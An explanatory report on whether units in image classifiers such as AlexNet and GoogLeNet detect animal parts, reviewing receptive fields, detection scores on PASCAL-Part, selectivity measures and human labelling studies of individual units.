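# Neurons that respond to animal parts in image networks, and whether they generalise across classes

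## How image networks come to contain units for object parts

An image classifier is a program that guesses what a photograph shows, choosing from a fixed list of object categories, or classes, such as tabby cat, school bus and pomeranian. Most classifiers of the past decade and more are neural networks, which turn pixels into a guess through a long chain of multiplications and additions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in that chain. When researchers examined the intermediate results, they found that some of them tracked pieces of objects. One rose when the picture contained a bird's leg, another when it contained a dog's snout. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, call such pieces semantic parts, regions of an object that people can interpret, like a wheel or a leg.

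Nobody had asked the networks for legs or snouts. To see how they could turn up anyway, it helps to take one network apart.

### One picture through AlexNet

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition. It is now outdated, but much of the early work on part units used it, and it is small enough to follow on paper. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained it on 1.3 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 class names.

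Training starts with random values for the network's 60 million adjustable numbers, most of which are weights that multiply other numbers. For each photograph, the network outputs a probability for every class. If p is the probability of the correct class, the error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Backpropagation calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. The training program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with more photographs. The only information that comes from a person looking at the photograph is its class name.

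AlexNet is a convolutional network, so its early layers, or stages of computation, consist of filters, which are small blocks of weights. The first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, with separate weights for red, green and blue. The network places each filter over the top left corner of a 227 by 227 pixel image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products. It replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and the result is called an activation. The network then moves the filter four pixels to the right and repeats the calculation, continuing across and down the whole image. Because the weights stay the same, the filter responds to the same pattern everywhere. This produces a 55 by 55 grid of activations, called the filter's feature map, with high values wherever the pattern occurs.

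A pooling step then shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in every small neighbourhood. The second layer works like the first, but its filters slide over these shrunken maps instead of the pixels. The fifth layer has 256 filters, each with a 13 by 13 map, which makes 43,264 activations in all. Another pooling step and three further layers without sliding filters turn these into the 1,000 class probabilities.

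| AlexNet layer | Filters | Filter size | Feature map | Image region behind one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 11 × 11 | 55 × 55 | 11 × 11 pixels |
| 2 | 256 | 5 × 5 | 27 × 27 | 51 × 51 pixels |
| 3 | 384 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 99 × 99 pixels |
| 4 | 384 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 131 × 131 pixels |
| 5 | 256 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 163 × 163 pixels |

Feucht and Bau (2024) note in *Neuron Interpretation* that some researchers use "neuron" for a whole filter with its map, while others call that a channel and use "neuron" for a single position on the map. Here, a unit in a convolutional network is one filter applied at every position, and it fires when its activation is high. A fifth-layer unit for cat noses, if there is one, would produce a map with mostly low values and a peak near the nose. If the cat moves 32 pixels to the right, the peak moves two cells to the right, because neighbouring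 cells in that layer correspond to places 16 pixels apart in the image.

The last column of the table gives the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect one activation. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a formula for its width:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

Here kₗ is the width of the filter or pooling window at step l, and s is the stride, the distance it moves each time. For AlexNet up to the fifth layer, including the two pooling steps before it, the sum is 1 + 10 + 8 + 32 + 16 + 32 + 32 + 32 = 163. The pooling after the fifth layer adds another 32, for a total of 195, which *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) also gives for that stage.

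A receptive field of 163 by 163 pixels covers about half the area of the image, much more than a nose usually does, but the pixels inside it do not count equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that influence follows a bell curve and that the region with real effect fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) compared the activations of all the units at one position with those at positions in other images. The closest matches resembled each other at the centres of their receptive fields, even where the fields took in large parts of the picture. A peak on the map therefore indicates a location, but only roughly. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues note that the part that activates a filter can lie well away from the centre of the field.

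Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches instead of sliding filters across it. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer then mixes information between patches before running each patch through a small network. A "unit" in a transformer is usually one entry in the middle of that small network. It has a value for every patch, so its activations also form a grid, but any patch can affect any value in that grid.

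### Why parts appear, and why they appear late

A first-layer filter covers a window 11 pixels wide, and a single weighted sum over so small an area can detect little more than an edge or a patch of colour. The second layer takes weighted sums of edge maps, so it can respond to a corner, where two edges meet. A later filter can respond to corners and textures in a certain arrangement. Because the network sets negative results to zero between layers, each layer can detect combinations that the layer below could not, over a wider stretch of the image. Without this step and the pooling, five layers of filters would be equivalent to one large filter.

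Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found this progression in a network very similar to AlexNet. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to more class-specific features such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. The lower layers also settled earlier in training, within a few passes through the images, whereas the upper layers took shape only after 40 to 50 passes.

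That explains why complex patterns come late, but not why a nose should be among them. Training strengthens any intermediate quantity that helps to raise the probability of the right class, and detecting a nose can do that even though ImageNet has no "nose" class and the error formula has no term for one. A cat's outline changes when it is curled up, stretched out or half behind a sofa, but its nose changes much less. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues give this as a general advantage of parts, which vary less within a class than whole objects do and are less affected by changes of pose.

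AlexNet has 1,000 classes but only 256 filters in its fifth layer, too few for each class to have its own. A filter that helps with many classes is therefore more useful than one that helps with a single class, which favours units for parts that many animals share. However, the classes include many breeds of dog, and units that respond to one kind of muzzle and not another help the network tell breeds apart. The training task alone does not determine which effect is stronger.

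In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) found a face detector in a network trained on ImageNet, which has no face class but many photographs containing faces. They built a tool that displays every feature map of the network, a near-copy of AlexNet, as it processes live webcam video. Unit 151 of the fifth layer kept responding to faces as people moved, turned and changed the lighting. The paper gives the same explanation as above, that a face is useful partial information for a later decision about the class. It also reports similar detectors for text and shoulders.

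Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested the argument more directly by comparing networks trained on different tasks. They tried the networks' filters as detectors of 105 annotated parts. An AlexNet trained only on class names for whole images did nearly as well as one trained further on boxes drawn round each object, so the part detectors did not come from the boxes. An AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, such as beaches, did worse. This fits the idea that networks learn part detectors to the extent that the task rewards them, since a network can recognise a beach from water and sky without detecting body parts. Parts that help to identify their object also had good detectors more often than other parts did.

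Even so, a network does not have to give a part its own unit. The error depends only on the final probabilities, so ten units that each carry some of the evidence for a nose can work as well as one that carries it all. The patterns that help with classification also do not have to match parts that people have names for. Yosinski and colleagues wrote that not all features correspond to natural parts, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found usable detectors for only about a third of their 105 parts, even after giving the filters generous help.

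### The pictures that gave people the idea

Researchers first described part units from images rather than measurements. The underlying method is older than AlexNet. According to Feucht and Bau, Dumitru Erhan proposed in 2009 to explain a unit by finding the input that maximises its activation. In a network for handwritten digits, this method produced strokes for units in the early layers and whole digits for units in the late ones.

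Zeiler and Fergus worked with real photographs instead. For a given unit, they found the nine strongest activations in a large image set. For each one, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's steps in reverse, back to the pixels, to produce a picture of what had activated the unit. The dog faces and birds' legs come from these pictures. For one fifth-layer unit, the nine photographs seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that the unit was responding to the grass behind the objects.

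Zeiler and Fergus also ran two tests that involved covering parts of photographs. In the first, they slid a grey square across an image and tracked the fifth-layer feature map that responded most strongly. When the square covered a pomeranian's face, both the map's activity and the predicted probability of "pomeranian" fell. In the second, they covered the same facial feature in five frontal photographs of dogs and measured how consistently the layer's activations changed from dog to dog, with lower scores meaning more consistent changes. In the fifth layer, covering an eye scored about 0.07 and covering the nose 0.079, against 0.107 for random regions. This suggests that the layer represented the same facial feature similarly in different dogs. But the test used only five dogs and measured the layer as a whole, so it could not show that any single unit was responsible.

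Simpler displays also suggested that some units respond to object parts, though not always exclusively. *Rich feature hierarchies* showed the sixteen image regions that most strongly activated each of a handful of units, and one of these units responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

By 2017 the pictures were clear enough to browse. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) returned to Erhan's approach with GoogLeNet, a deeper convolutional network also trained on ImageNet. They began with random noise and altered it step by step to raise one unit's activation. This alone produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit but doesn't look like anything recognisable. They therefore shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that still activated the unit after these changes survived.

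The appendix to *Feature Visualization* goes through the network layer by layer, from 3a to 5b. Layers 3a and 3b show textures. Object parts start to appear in 4a, which has a unit captioned "dog eyes". Layer 4c has many wheel detectors and a unit for dogs on leashes. Layer 4d has units for dog snouts and snake heads, and 4e has units for cat fur and turtle shells, although the turtle-shell unit also responds to fretted instruments. In 5b the images are collages that are hard to connect with any one idea. Units for object parts are therefore mostly in the middle and later layers, with fewer by 5b.

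These captions are a person's reading of selected examples. They show that a snout can excite a unit strongly, but not how often the unit fires on other things or misses a snout. Olah and colleagues had this problem with unit 143 of layer 4a. The optimised image had two eyes and downward curves, and looked like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes and one curved upwards, but all had the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog's coat.

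Suppose someone sorts a large collection of photographs by how strongly they activate one unit, and every photograph at the top shows a cat's nose. The unit could be detecting cats, cat noses, noses in general, or small dark shapes in fur, since any of these could put the same photographs at the top. Other images could help distinguish them. A cat detector should also fire on a cat seen from behind. A cat-nose detector should respond weakly to that image and to a spaniel's nose. A general nose detector should fire on the spaniel, and perhaps on a human face. A detector of small dark shapes in fur would fire on a black button sewn to a fur coat.

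## When a unit counts as a part detector

Calling a unit a cat-nose detector can mean one or more of three claims: that a cat's nose can make it fire, that it fires on most cats' noses, and that it fires on little else. People often conflate these claims, but one can be true without the others. A unit that fires on any patch of fur will fire on nearly every cat's nose, but also on ears, tails and rabbits. A unit that fires only on pink noses seen from the front will rarely fire on anything other than a cat's nose, though it will miss most of them.

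Optimised images and the photographs that activate a unit most strongly show only that a nose can make it fire. Someone has to mark every nose in a set of images to count how often the unit misses a nose or fires on something else.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A unit outputs a number, and it counts as firing when that number exceeds a chosen threshold. For a possible nose detector, the hit rate, or recall, is the share of noses on which the unit fires. The false-alarm rate is the share of noseless patches on which it fires. Precision is the share of its firings that fall on a nose.

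Suppose 200 of 10,000 image patches show a cat's nose, and a unit has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Unit fires | Unit does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's nose | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No cat's nose | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The unit fires 670 times and is right 180 times, so its precision is 27%. Both rates looked good, but patches without a nose are 49 times as common as patches with one, and 5% of a large number is more than 90% of a small one. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of patches that show the part, then

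precision = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π))

The same unit would have a precision of 95% if half of the patches contained noses, but less than 2% if only one in a thousand did. Precision therefore depends on how common the part is in the images as well as on the unit. To reach 90% precision in the original example without losing any hits, the unit could produce at most 20 false alarms, a rate of 0.2%.

Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Average precision (AP) avoids the need to choose a threshold. The tester sorts all of a unit's detections from strongest to weakest and, going down the list, notes the precision so far at each real nose. A nose that never appears counts as zero. AP is the average over all the noses, usually multiplied by 100. Suppose there are three noses and the unit's detections fall, in order of strength, on a nose, a button, a nose and two more buttons.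 The precision is 1 at the first nose and 2/3 at the second, and the third nose never appears, so the AP is 100 × (1 + 0.67 + 0) / 3, or 56. A unit that detected every nose more strongly than anything else would score 100.

AP also does not require counting the places without a nose, so it is practical for searching whole photographs, which do not divide naturally into patches.

### Testing AlexNet on 105 parts

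Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used AP to test the units of an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet images and then fine-tuned to detect objects. Their images came from PASCAL-Part, where annotators had outlined object parts pixel by pixel. The team drew a box around each outline, merged labels such as front-left and back-left car wheel, and dropped parts that averaged 15 pixels or less across or had ten or fewer examples. This left 105 parts from 16 object classes.

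They cropped each photograph to one object, ran it through the network, and treated every local peak in a unit's feature map as a detection, however weak. The activation at the peak was the detection's score, and the peak's receptive field was the first estimate of the part's location. A detection was correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with an annotated box was at least 0.4. IoU is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover.

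A raw receptive field can seldom meet that standard. In the fifth layer it is 163 pixels wide, so a nose of 30 by 30 pixels entirely inside it gives an IoU of 900/26,569, or about 0.03. A square part would have to be at least 103 pixels wide to pass. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore fitted a correction, called box regression, for each pair of unit and part. A linear formula takes the position of the peak and the nine activations in the 3 by 3 block around it, and predicts the centre, width and height of the part. They reasoned that if a unit always peaks at the same place relative to a part, it is responding to that part, even if its receptive field covers much more. The best fifth-layer unit for each part averaged 6.1 AP without regression and 19.0 with it.

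One unit might also cover only some of a part's appearances, such as wheels seen from the side. To find units that complement each other, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It started with 200 random sets of about five units each and scored each set by the AP of its pooled detections. It then recombined and altered the better sets for 100 generations. Ten runs for car wheels, each with a different random start, averaged 39.42 AP with a standard deviation of 0.03, so chance hardly affected the result.

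Other conditions also favoured the units. The network had been trained on the test photographs, and the researchers fitted the regression and the combinations on them too. They looked for each part only inside objects of its own class. For cat heads they used only crops of cats, so firing on dogs' heads or on cushions elsewhere in the room did not lower a unit's score. A high AP for cat heads therefore means that a unit fires on little else within a cat, but it may still fire on other objects.

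Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts had a set of fifth-layer units that scored above 30 AP, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues describe as a generous threshold. 71 parts met a looser standard, which ignored false detections and required only that a set of units find more than half of the part's instances. So for at least 37 parts, some set of units responds to most instances but also to so much else that it makes a poor detector.

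The scores varied greatly between parts. Gonzalez-Garcia's doctoral thesis, *Image context for object detection, object context for part detection* (2017), gives a longer list of scores. The table below shows some of the animal parts and, for comparison, the human head.

| Part | AP of best first-layer unit | AP of best fifth-layer unit | AP of best fifth-layer combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
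| Cat ear | 1.9 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Cat eye | 0.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Cat torso | 35.8 | 50.8 | 55.0 |
| Bird head | 5.7 | 23.8 | 30.3 |
| Bird beak | 0.8 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| Cow head | 12.9 | 24.6 | 41.7 |
| Cow muzzle | 3.4 | 16.7 | 26.2 |
| Horse head | 5.4 | 16.1 | 27.7 |
| Horse muzzle | 3.2 | 12.1 | 17.5 |
| Horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 |
| Person head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 |

Cat heads score well, cat ears score poorly, and cat eyes barely score at all. For bird beaks, the best single unit scores 2.1 and a combination of 28 units scores only 6.6. Cow and horse muzzles score higher, but both are below 30. The 105 parts also include cat noses, with 486 training examples, and dog noses, with 612, but the thesis does not list their scores.

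The human head is the clearest case of a single unit detecting a part on its own. One unit reached 58.2 AP, and the search found no combination of units that improved on it. This is consistent with the face detector that Yosinski and colleagues observed using a webcam, although they used a different copy of the network, so the two units may not be the same.

### What the scores measure besides part detection

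The first-layer column shows how much the regression contributed. First-layer units detect little more than edges and patches of colour, yet with regression one scored 48.7 on horse torsos and another scored 73.0 on bottle bodies. Without regression, first-layer units scored zero on horse and cow torsos. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues explain that the regression enlarges the tiny receptive field to the right size. The regression also receives the position of each peak within a crop that always frames the object, so it can learn roughly where a torso usually lies.

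This affects the count of 34. Bottle bodies and the torsos of horses, sheep, cows, cats and birds all scored above 30 AP with a single first-layer unit. These six parts pass the test, but that is not good evidence that the network has units for them. The evidence is stronger for heads, because a first-layer unit detects them poorly and a fifth-layer unit does much better. For cat heads, AP rises from 16.8 to 53.9.

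Small parts have the opposite problem. If a predicted box is the right size but 16 pixels (one step on a fifth-layer map) too far to one side, a head 100 pixels wide still gives an IoU of 0.72 and counts as found, while a nose 30 pixels wide gives 0.30 and counts as both a miss and a false detection. The regression can correct some of these errors by using the activations around the peak, but a low score for a small part could still mean that the unit responds to the part and the procedure places the box badly. The score of 6.6 for beaks therefore shows that no set of units locates beaks well under these conditions, but a beak unit could still exist.

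Across all 105 parts, the correlation between AP and a part's size relative to its object was 0.7. But bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and human heads had an AP of around 60 despite covering only about a fifth of the object. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute this to how useful these parts are for recognising the object, which they measured by blacking out each part and recording how far the class score fell. Usefulness had a correlation of 0.65 with AP and 0.87 with size, perhaps partly because blacking out a large part removes more of the picture. These high-scoring small parts suggest that usefulness has an effect of its own, but the correlations alone cannot separate it from the effect of size.

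The average AP of the best combinations rose with depth, from 9.6 in the first layer to 14.4, 19.1, 21.1 and 24.2 in the fifth. Individual parts did not always follow this trend. The best single unit for cat eyes was in the third layer, with an AP of 10.8, and the best fifth-layer unit scored less than half that. An eye is a small, dark, round shape that a middle layer can pick out, and later layers may merge it into a face.

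In that layer, AlexNet averaged 23.2 when trained on class names alone and 18.1 when trained on scenes. VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers instead of five, reached 26.1 when trained on boxes but only 22.1 on class names alone, slightly below AlexNet. Greater depth alone therefore did not produce better part detectors in this comparison.

Both networks are convolutional, and their numbers do not apply to vision transformers. The test relies on a unit's map peaking near whatever caused the peak, but a transformer unit could respond to a nose while its map peaks somewhere else.

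### Units described as object detectors

The PASCAL-Part test measured responses only inside objects of one class, so it could not show how often a unit fires on anything else. In *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared each unit's responses across all of ImageNet's classes. They studied detectors for whole objects rather than parts, but the same three claims apply.

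One study ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers. Units in the fifth layer each give a map of activations, while those in the sixth and seventh each give one activation for the whole image. Other researchers had counted a unit as an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed the same thing. By a similar count, unit 1199 of the sixth layer was an excellent detector of monarch butterflies, which appeared in 59 of its top 60 images.

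However, the set contained 1,241 monarch photographs, so those 59 are only 5% of them. The others were spread over the unit's whole range of activations, and 72 produced no activation. With the threshold set at the top 60 images, almost every image the unit responds to is a monarch, but it misses 95% of monarchs. Gale and colleagues also measured what percentage of a class's images activated a unit more strongly than every image from any other class. The highest result was 8%, so no unit in the study could do much better under a strict threshold.

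Lowering the threshold raises the hit rate but also lets in other images. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit that fires equally often on everything scores 0. The best unit, another one for monarchs, scored 0.91. That is very good by most standards, yet they report that over 99% of the images above its threshold were not monarchs. They call this share the false-alarm rate, but in this report's terms it is one minus the precision. The figure also seems slightly too high. An informedness of 0.91 means a false-alarm rate of at most 9%, or about 65,000 images. At that maximum, the unit would also fire on every monarch, and about 98% of its firings would be wrong.

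As in the cat-nose example, much of the low precision comes from how rare each class is among a thousand. Monarchs make up about one in 580 of the images, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are monarchs. If half the images had been monarchs, the same unit at the same threshold would have been right at least 91% of the time.

Another common measure does not reveal this problem. It takes a unit's average activation on one class, subtracts its average on all other images, and divides the difference by the sum of the two averages. A score of 0.9 means the unit's average activation on the class is 19 times its average elsewhere. In AlexNet's seventh layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9 for some class, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 in their top 60 images. An average can be high because of a few very strong responses, and it doesn't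 show how many images from other classes produce equally strong ones.

Gale and colleagues found similar results in GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They looked at the units that an automatic labelling method had ranked as the best bus detectors in each network. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, this unit's activation averaged 72.5 on buses and 22.8 on everything else, but none of the 60 images that activated it most came from a bus class.

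These results are strong evidence against units that detect whole objects, but weaker evidence against part detectors, because Gale and colleagues scored each unit against ImageNet's class names. Suppose a unit fires on every dog's nose and on nothing else, and the images include 100 equally common breeds. The unit would detect dog noses perfectly, but its precision as a pomeranian detector would be 1%. Gale and colleagues similarly conclude that their butterfly unit responds to an unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. That feature might be a part or a pattern of orange and black.

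### Whether a weak detector can still be useful

Gale and colleagues think that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is partly a question of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. At the threshold in the example, the cat-nose unit has 180 hits, 20 misses and 490 false alarms, so it meets the first condition but not the second.

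A defender of such units can reply that a network never relies on one unit alone. Before the cat-nose unit fires, the odds that a patch shows a nose are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. The unit is 18 times as likely to fire on a nose as on anything else, so when it fires, the odds rise to 18 to 49. This is a large increase, though still far from certainty, and other units can raise the odds further.

If three units have the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent, at least two of them will fire on about 194 of the 200 noses and about 71 of the other 9,800 patches. Requiring at least two to fire therefore raises the hit rate from 90% to 97% and the precision from 27% to 73%. Requiring all three raises precision above 99% but lowers the hit rate to 73%. A later layer can apply such rules through its weighted sums.

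The argument depends on the errors being independent. If all three units respond to small dark shapes in fur, they will all fire on the same button, and the second and third will add nothing. The PASCAL-Part experiment offers some evidence that the best units overlap. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues pooled the highest-scoring units for each part, using as many as the genetic algorithm had chosen, the average AP was 18.8, slightly worse than the 19.0 of the best unit alone. They found that the top units often captured the same aspect of a part. The genetic algorithm's combinations reached 24.2, and 57% of the units it chose were not among the top scorers, so the units that complement each other are often not the ones that perform best individually.

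Pooling units raised the average AP modestly, from 19.0 to 24.2, but this does not show how much information the fifth layer holds about parts when the next layer combines its units. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a detection if any unit in the set produced it, so each added unit could find more instances but could not cancel another unit's false detections. Pooling all 256 units reduced the average AP to 9.2. A weighted sum could instead give little weight to a peak that only one unit produced.

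Gale and colleagues accept that the units carry some information, and cite a study in which removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the matching classes more than of others. But contributing to recognition does not justify calling a unit a part detector. Anyone who takes the example unit's firing to mean "cat's nose" will be wrong 490 times out of 670.

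## How people name a unit

A program runs a large set of photographs through the network, ranks them by how strongly they activate a unit, and keeps the top ten or so. It then highlights the region of each photograph where the unit fires. A person looks for something that the highlighted regions share. If nearly all of them show a dog's snout, the person names the unit "dog snout".

Highlighting narrows the choice of names, since ten photographs of dogs would otherwise suggest only "dog". But the highlighted region is coarse. In AlexNet's fifth layer, a patch over a small nose often includes some of the mouth and cheeks, so the person naming the unit has to choose between "nose", "muzzle" and "face".

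Photographs also show several things at once, only one of which may activate the unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a feather unit. The photographs that activate it most would probably all be of birds, so they would also show beaks, claws and blue sky. A synthetic image, built up from noise to activate the unit, should contain only what raises the activation, so the image for a feather unit should show feathers without a beak.

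A single synthetic image can still mislead, as with the GoogLeNet unit that seemed to detect dogs' heads until further images pointed to fur. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore generated a batch of images for each unit, making them as different from one another as they could while still activating the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. However, whatever pushes a unit past its natural maximum may play little part in its response to an ordinary picture. They made no synthetic images for vision transformers, because the only method that gave intelligible pictures added so much noise that it amounted to a random search.

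### Two annotators and 4,096 questions

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used the naming procedure to count the units that respond to any part, including parts not outlined in PASCAL-Part. They took the 256 fifth-layer filters of the AlexNet from their detection test and the same 16 object classes. For each filter and class, they made a sheet of the ten objects in that class that activated the filter most. They dimmed each picture except where the filter fired and marked the peak with a green square.

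The annotator decided whether the highlighted areas covered the same concept in at least seven of the ten pictures. The possible answers were yes (a semantic part, background, or something else), no, and not sure. After a yes, the annotator typed a name.

Two expert annotators each took half of the classes, plus one class from the other's half as a check. They chose the same one of the five answers on 79% of the questions they shared. This figure covers only the kind of answer, so it does not show how often both would have written the same name, such as "muzzle". Chance agreement would also be high, because most answers were "no". Two people who gave the five answers in the annotators' average proportions, without looking at the pictures, would agree about 62% of the time.

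On average, the annotators linked 7% of the filters, or about 18 of the 256, to a part of the class in question. Several of these filters could be linked to the same part. Another 3% fired on background such as grass, road or sky, and 10% on something else. That last group included colours, textures, pieces of a part, several parts together, and areas half on a part and half on the background. The annotators found no common concept for 78% of the filters.

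The 7% is an average over separate classes. A filter could have a part name for cats but none for buses, so the share of filters with a part name in at least one class is at least 7% and could be far higher.

### Why people found 59 parts and the detection test 34

This method assigned a filter to 59 of the 105 annotated parts, compared with the 34 that passed the detection test. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the gap to the ten-picture test being much easier to pass. The detection test counted every instance of a part, penalised false detections and required an accurate box. Ten pictures cover only about 2% of the 486 cat noses. A filter could fire on seven noses, miss the other 479, fire on something else in the remaining three pictures and still count as a nose filter.

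Only 24 parts passed both tests, so people named 35 parts that the detection test had rejected. Some of these probably have weak detectors whose strongest responses look convincing. Others may be small parts that the detection procedure failed to box accurately. The two tests don't distinguish between these cases.

Ten parts passed the detection test but didn't get a name. Four were views of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus, which are hardly parts in the usual sense. Four were animal torsos, and the other two were the aeroplane's stern and the bottle's body. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that people preferred more local names, such as "back" and "belly", to "torso". A less favourable explanation is that the torsos and the bottle's body passed only with the help of box regression, so there may have been no torso filter to name.

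The annotators also named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part does not include, such as a dog's forehead, a horse's shoulder, a cat's back, and the bellies of birds, cows, horses and sheep.

### Sixty thousand descriptions

The largest collection of human descriptions of units comes from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022), which gathered them to train MILAN, a program that writes such descriptions itself. The collection has three descriptions, from different people, for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks. Four of the networks classify images, with an AlexNet and a much deeper ResNet152 for objects and another pair for scenes. Two generate images, and the last is DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without class names.

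Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw the 15 images that activated a unit most. Highlighting marked the positions where the activation was in the unit's top 1%. The workers had to summarise everything inside the highlighted regions in one sentence, and were told that the regions might show one thing or several. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid eight cents. To qualify, workers first had to pick the best description for two units of another network.

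The descriptions average four and a half words. For the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, adjectives fall from 24% of the words in the first layer's descriptions to 10% in the fifth's, while nouns rise from 38% to 46%. This fits the progression from colours and textures to objects and their parts, although counting nouns does not distinguish whole objects ("dog") from parts ("dog's nose").

Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which compares two sentences by the meanings of their words and gives identical sentences a score of 1. The average score between people describing the same unit ranged from 0.17 for the scene-trained ResNet152 to 0.27 for the scene-trained AlexNet, with 0.25 for the AlexNet trained on ImageNet. These scores are low, but they do not separate disagreement about the unit from differences in wording. One person may write "dog snouts" and another "the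 lower half of animals' faces" after noticing the same thing.

Unlike the two experts, these workers had to describe every unit, so a description is not evidence that a unit responds to one thing. One unit in the paper fires on both dog faces and cupcakes, so a correct description must include both. Other descriptions are correct but too broad. For one third-layer AlexNet unit, people described text in general, although the unit responds specifically to text on screens. A person could make the same mistake by writing "noses" for a unit that fires only on cat noses.

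People who look only inside the highlighted regions can also miss context that affects whether a unit fires. Hernandez and colleagues describe a unit in a scene network that fires on grass near animals but not on grass without them. Anyone who followed the instructions exactly would write "grass" and leave out the animals, because they lie outside the highlighted regions.

### Why the strongest images can mislead

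These names may be unreliable because they all depend on the images that activate a unit most. A person sees only the top ten or so of the thousands of images that activate the unit to some degree, and the unit may respond to other things in the rest. The next layer receives weak activations as well as strong ones, so a name can fit every image the person saw and still be wrong for most of the images on which the unit affects the result.

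Some units may respond to other things below their top-ranked images, while others may not. But even a small difference in preference can make a unit's name misleading. For example, a unit that responds to noses in general might be tested on 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs. If its activations followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both animals, and averaged 10 for cats and 9 for dogs, about 14 of the 15 strongest images would show cats, and most people would call it a cat-nose unit. Yet the average dog would activate it 90% as strongly as the average cat, and a randomly chosen dog would activate it more strongly than a randomly chosen cat about one time in four. Similarly, a unit whose top images are all human faces might also respond to animal faces.

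Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues sorted the images by class, which avoids this mistake because the dogs would have their own sheet. But this can make a filter seem to respond to a class when it barely fires on it, because every class has ten strongest images, however weak the responses are.

### Asking people to predict a unit's response

If the top images give people an accurate idea of what a unit responds to, people should also be able to predict its response to images they have not seen. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. On one side of a screen, participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly, and on the other, nine from the bottom of its range. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme. Participants had to pick the one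 that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as examples and 82% of the time with synthetic images. With no examples, they were close to guessing. In a second experiment, 23 people scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images, and those who knew convolutional networks did no better than those who did not. Units that had looked especially interpretable were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones. Borowski and colleagues noticed that the easy units tended to show clear object parts or shapes, but said they were often surprised when participants chose correctly.

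Photographs may have done better than synthetic images partly because the new images were also photographs from the same extremes. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images. The task has a more serious limitation for naming parts, because people can succeed with the wrong part in mind. Someone who mistakes a feather unit for a beak unit will still correctly choose a photograph of a bird over one of a car.

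Zimmermann and colleagues extended the test to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and two were trained on 400 million images. People scored around 80% with photographs for all nine, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Photographs were again more useful than synthetic images wherever the researchers tested both.

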